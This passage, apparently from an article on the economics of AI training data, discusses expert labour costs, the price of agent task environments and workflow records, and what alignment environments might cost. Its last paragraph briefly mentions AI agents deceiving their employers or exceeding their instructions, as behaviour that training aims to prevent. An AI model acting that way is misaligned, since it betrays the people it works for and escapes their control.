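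It is less clear that experts' hourly pay is rising. Zhu and Kang say the cost of human labour has been increasing, while Lambert says it has been roughly constant. The advertised rates for 2026 don't settle the question because they cover different jobs at different companies. But there is some evidence that the mix of workers is changing. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. The average price a developer pays can rise quickly when attorneys replace general labellers, even if neither group gets a pay rise.

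Developers have also started buying complete tasks for AI agents, which cost more than comparisons. 硅星人Pro gives the example of asking a model to arrange a trip to Shanghai to meet someone. The supplier has to build a working copy of a company's email, calendar and booking system, reset it between attempts, and devise a way to grade the result. Checking that the model sent an email is easy, but someone also has to specify what makes a good itinerary, and some tasks have over a hundred such criteria. People in the industry told 硅星人Pro that records of users' actions sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $140 to $420), and that records of complete workflows can reach 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

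Most of these tasks teach models to do office work, so their cost isn't an alignment cost. Suppliers can also sell some environments to several customers, and buyers can turn 100,000 items into 300,000 by varying them. But developers may increasingly need the same kind of environment to train agents not to deceive their employers or exceed their instructions, because comparing two short replies reveals little about how an agent behaves over a long task. At $1,400 each, 10,000 such items would cost $14 million, about twice the full cost of a million ordinary human comparisons.
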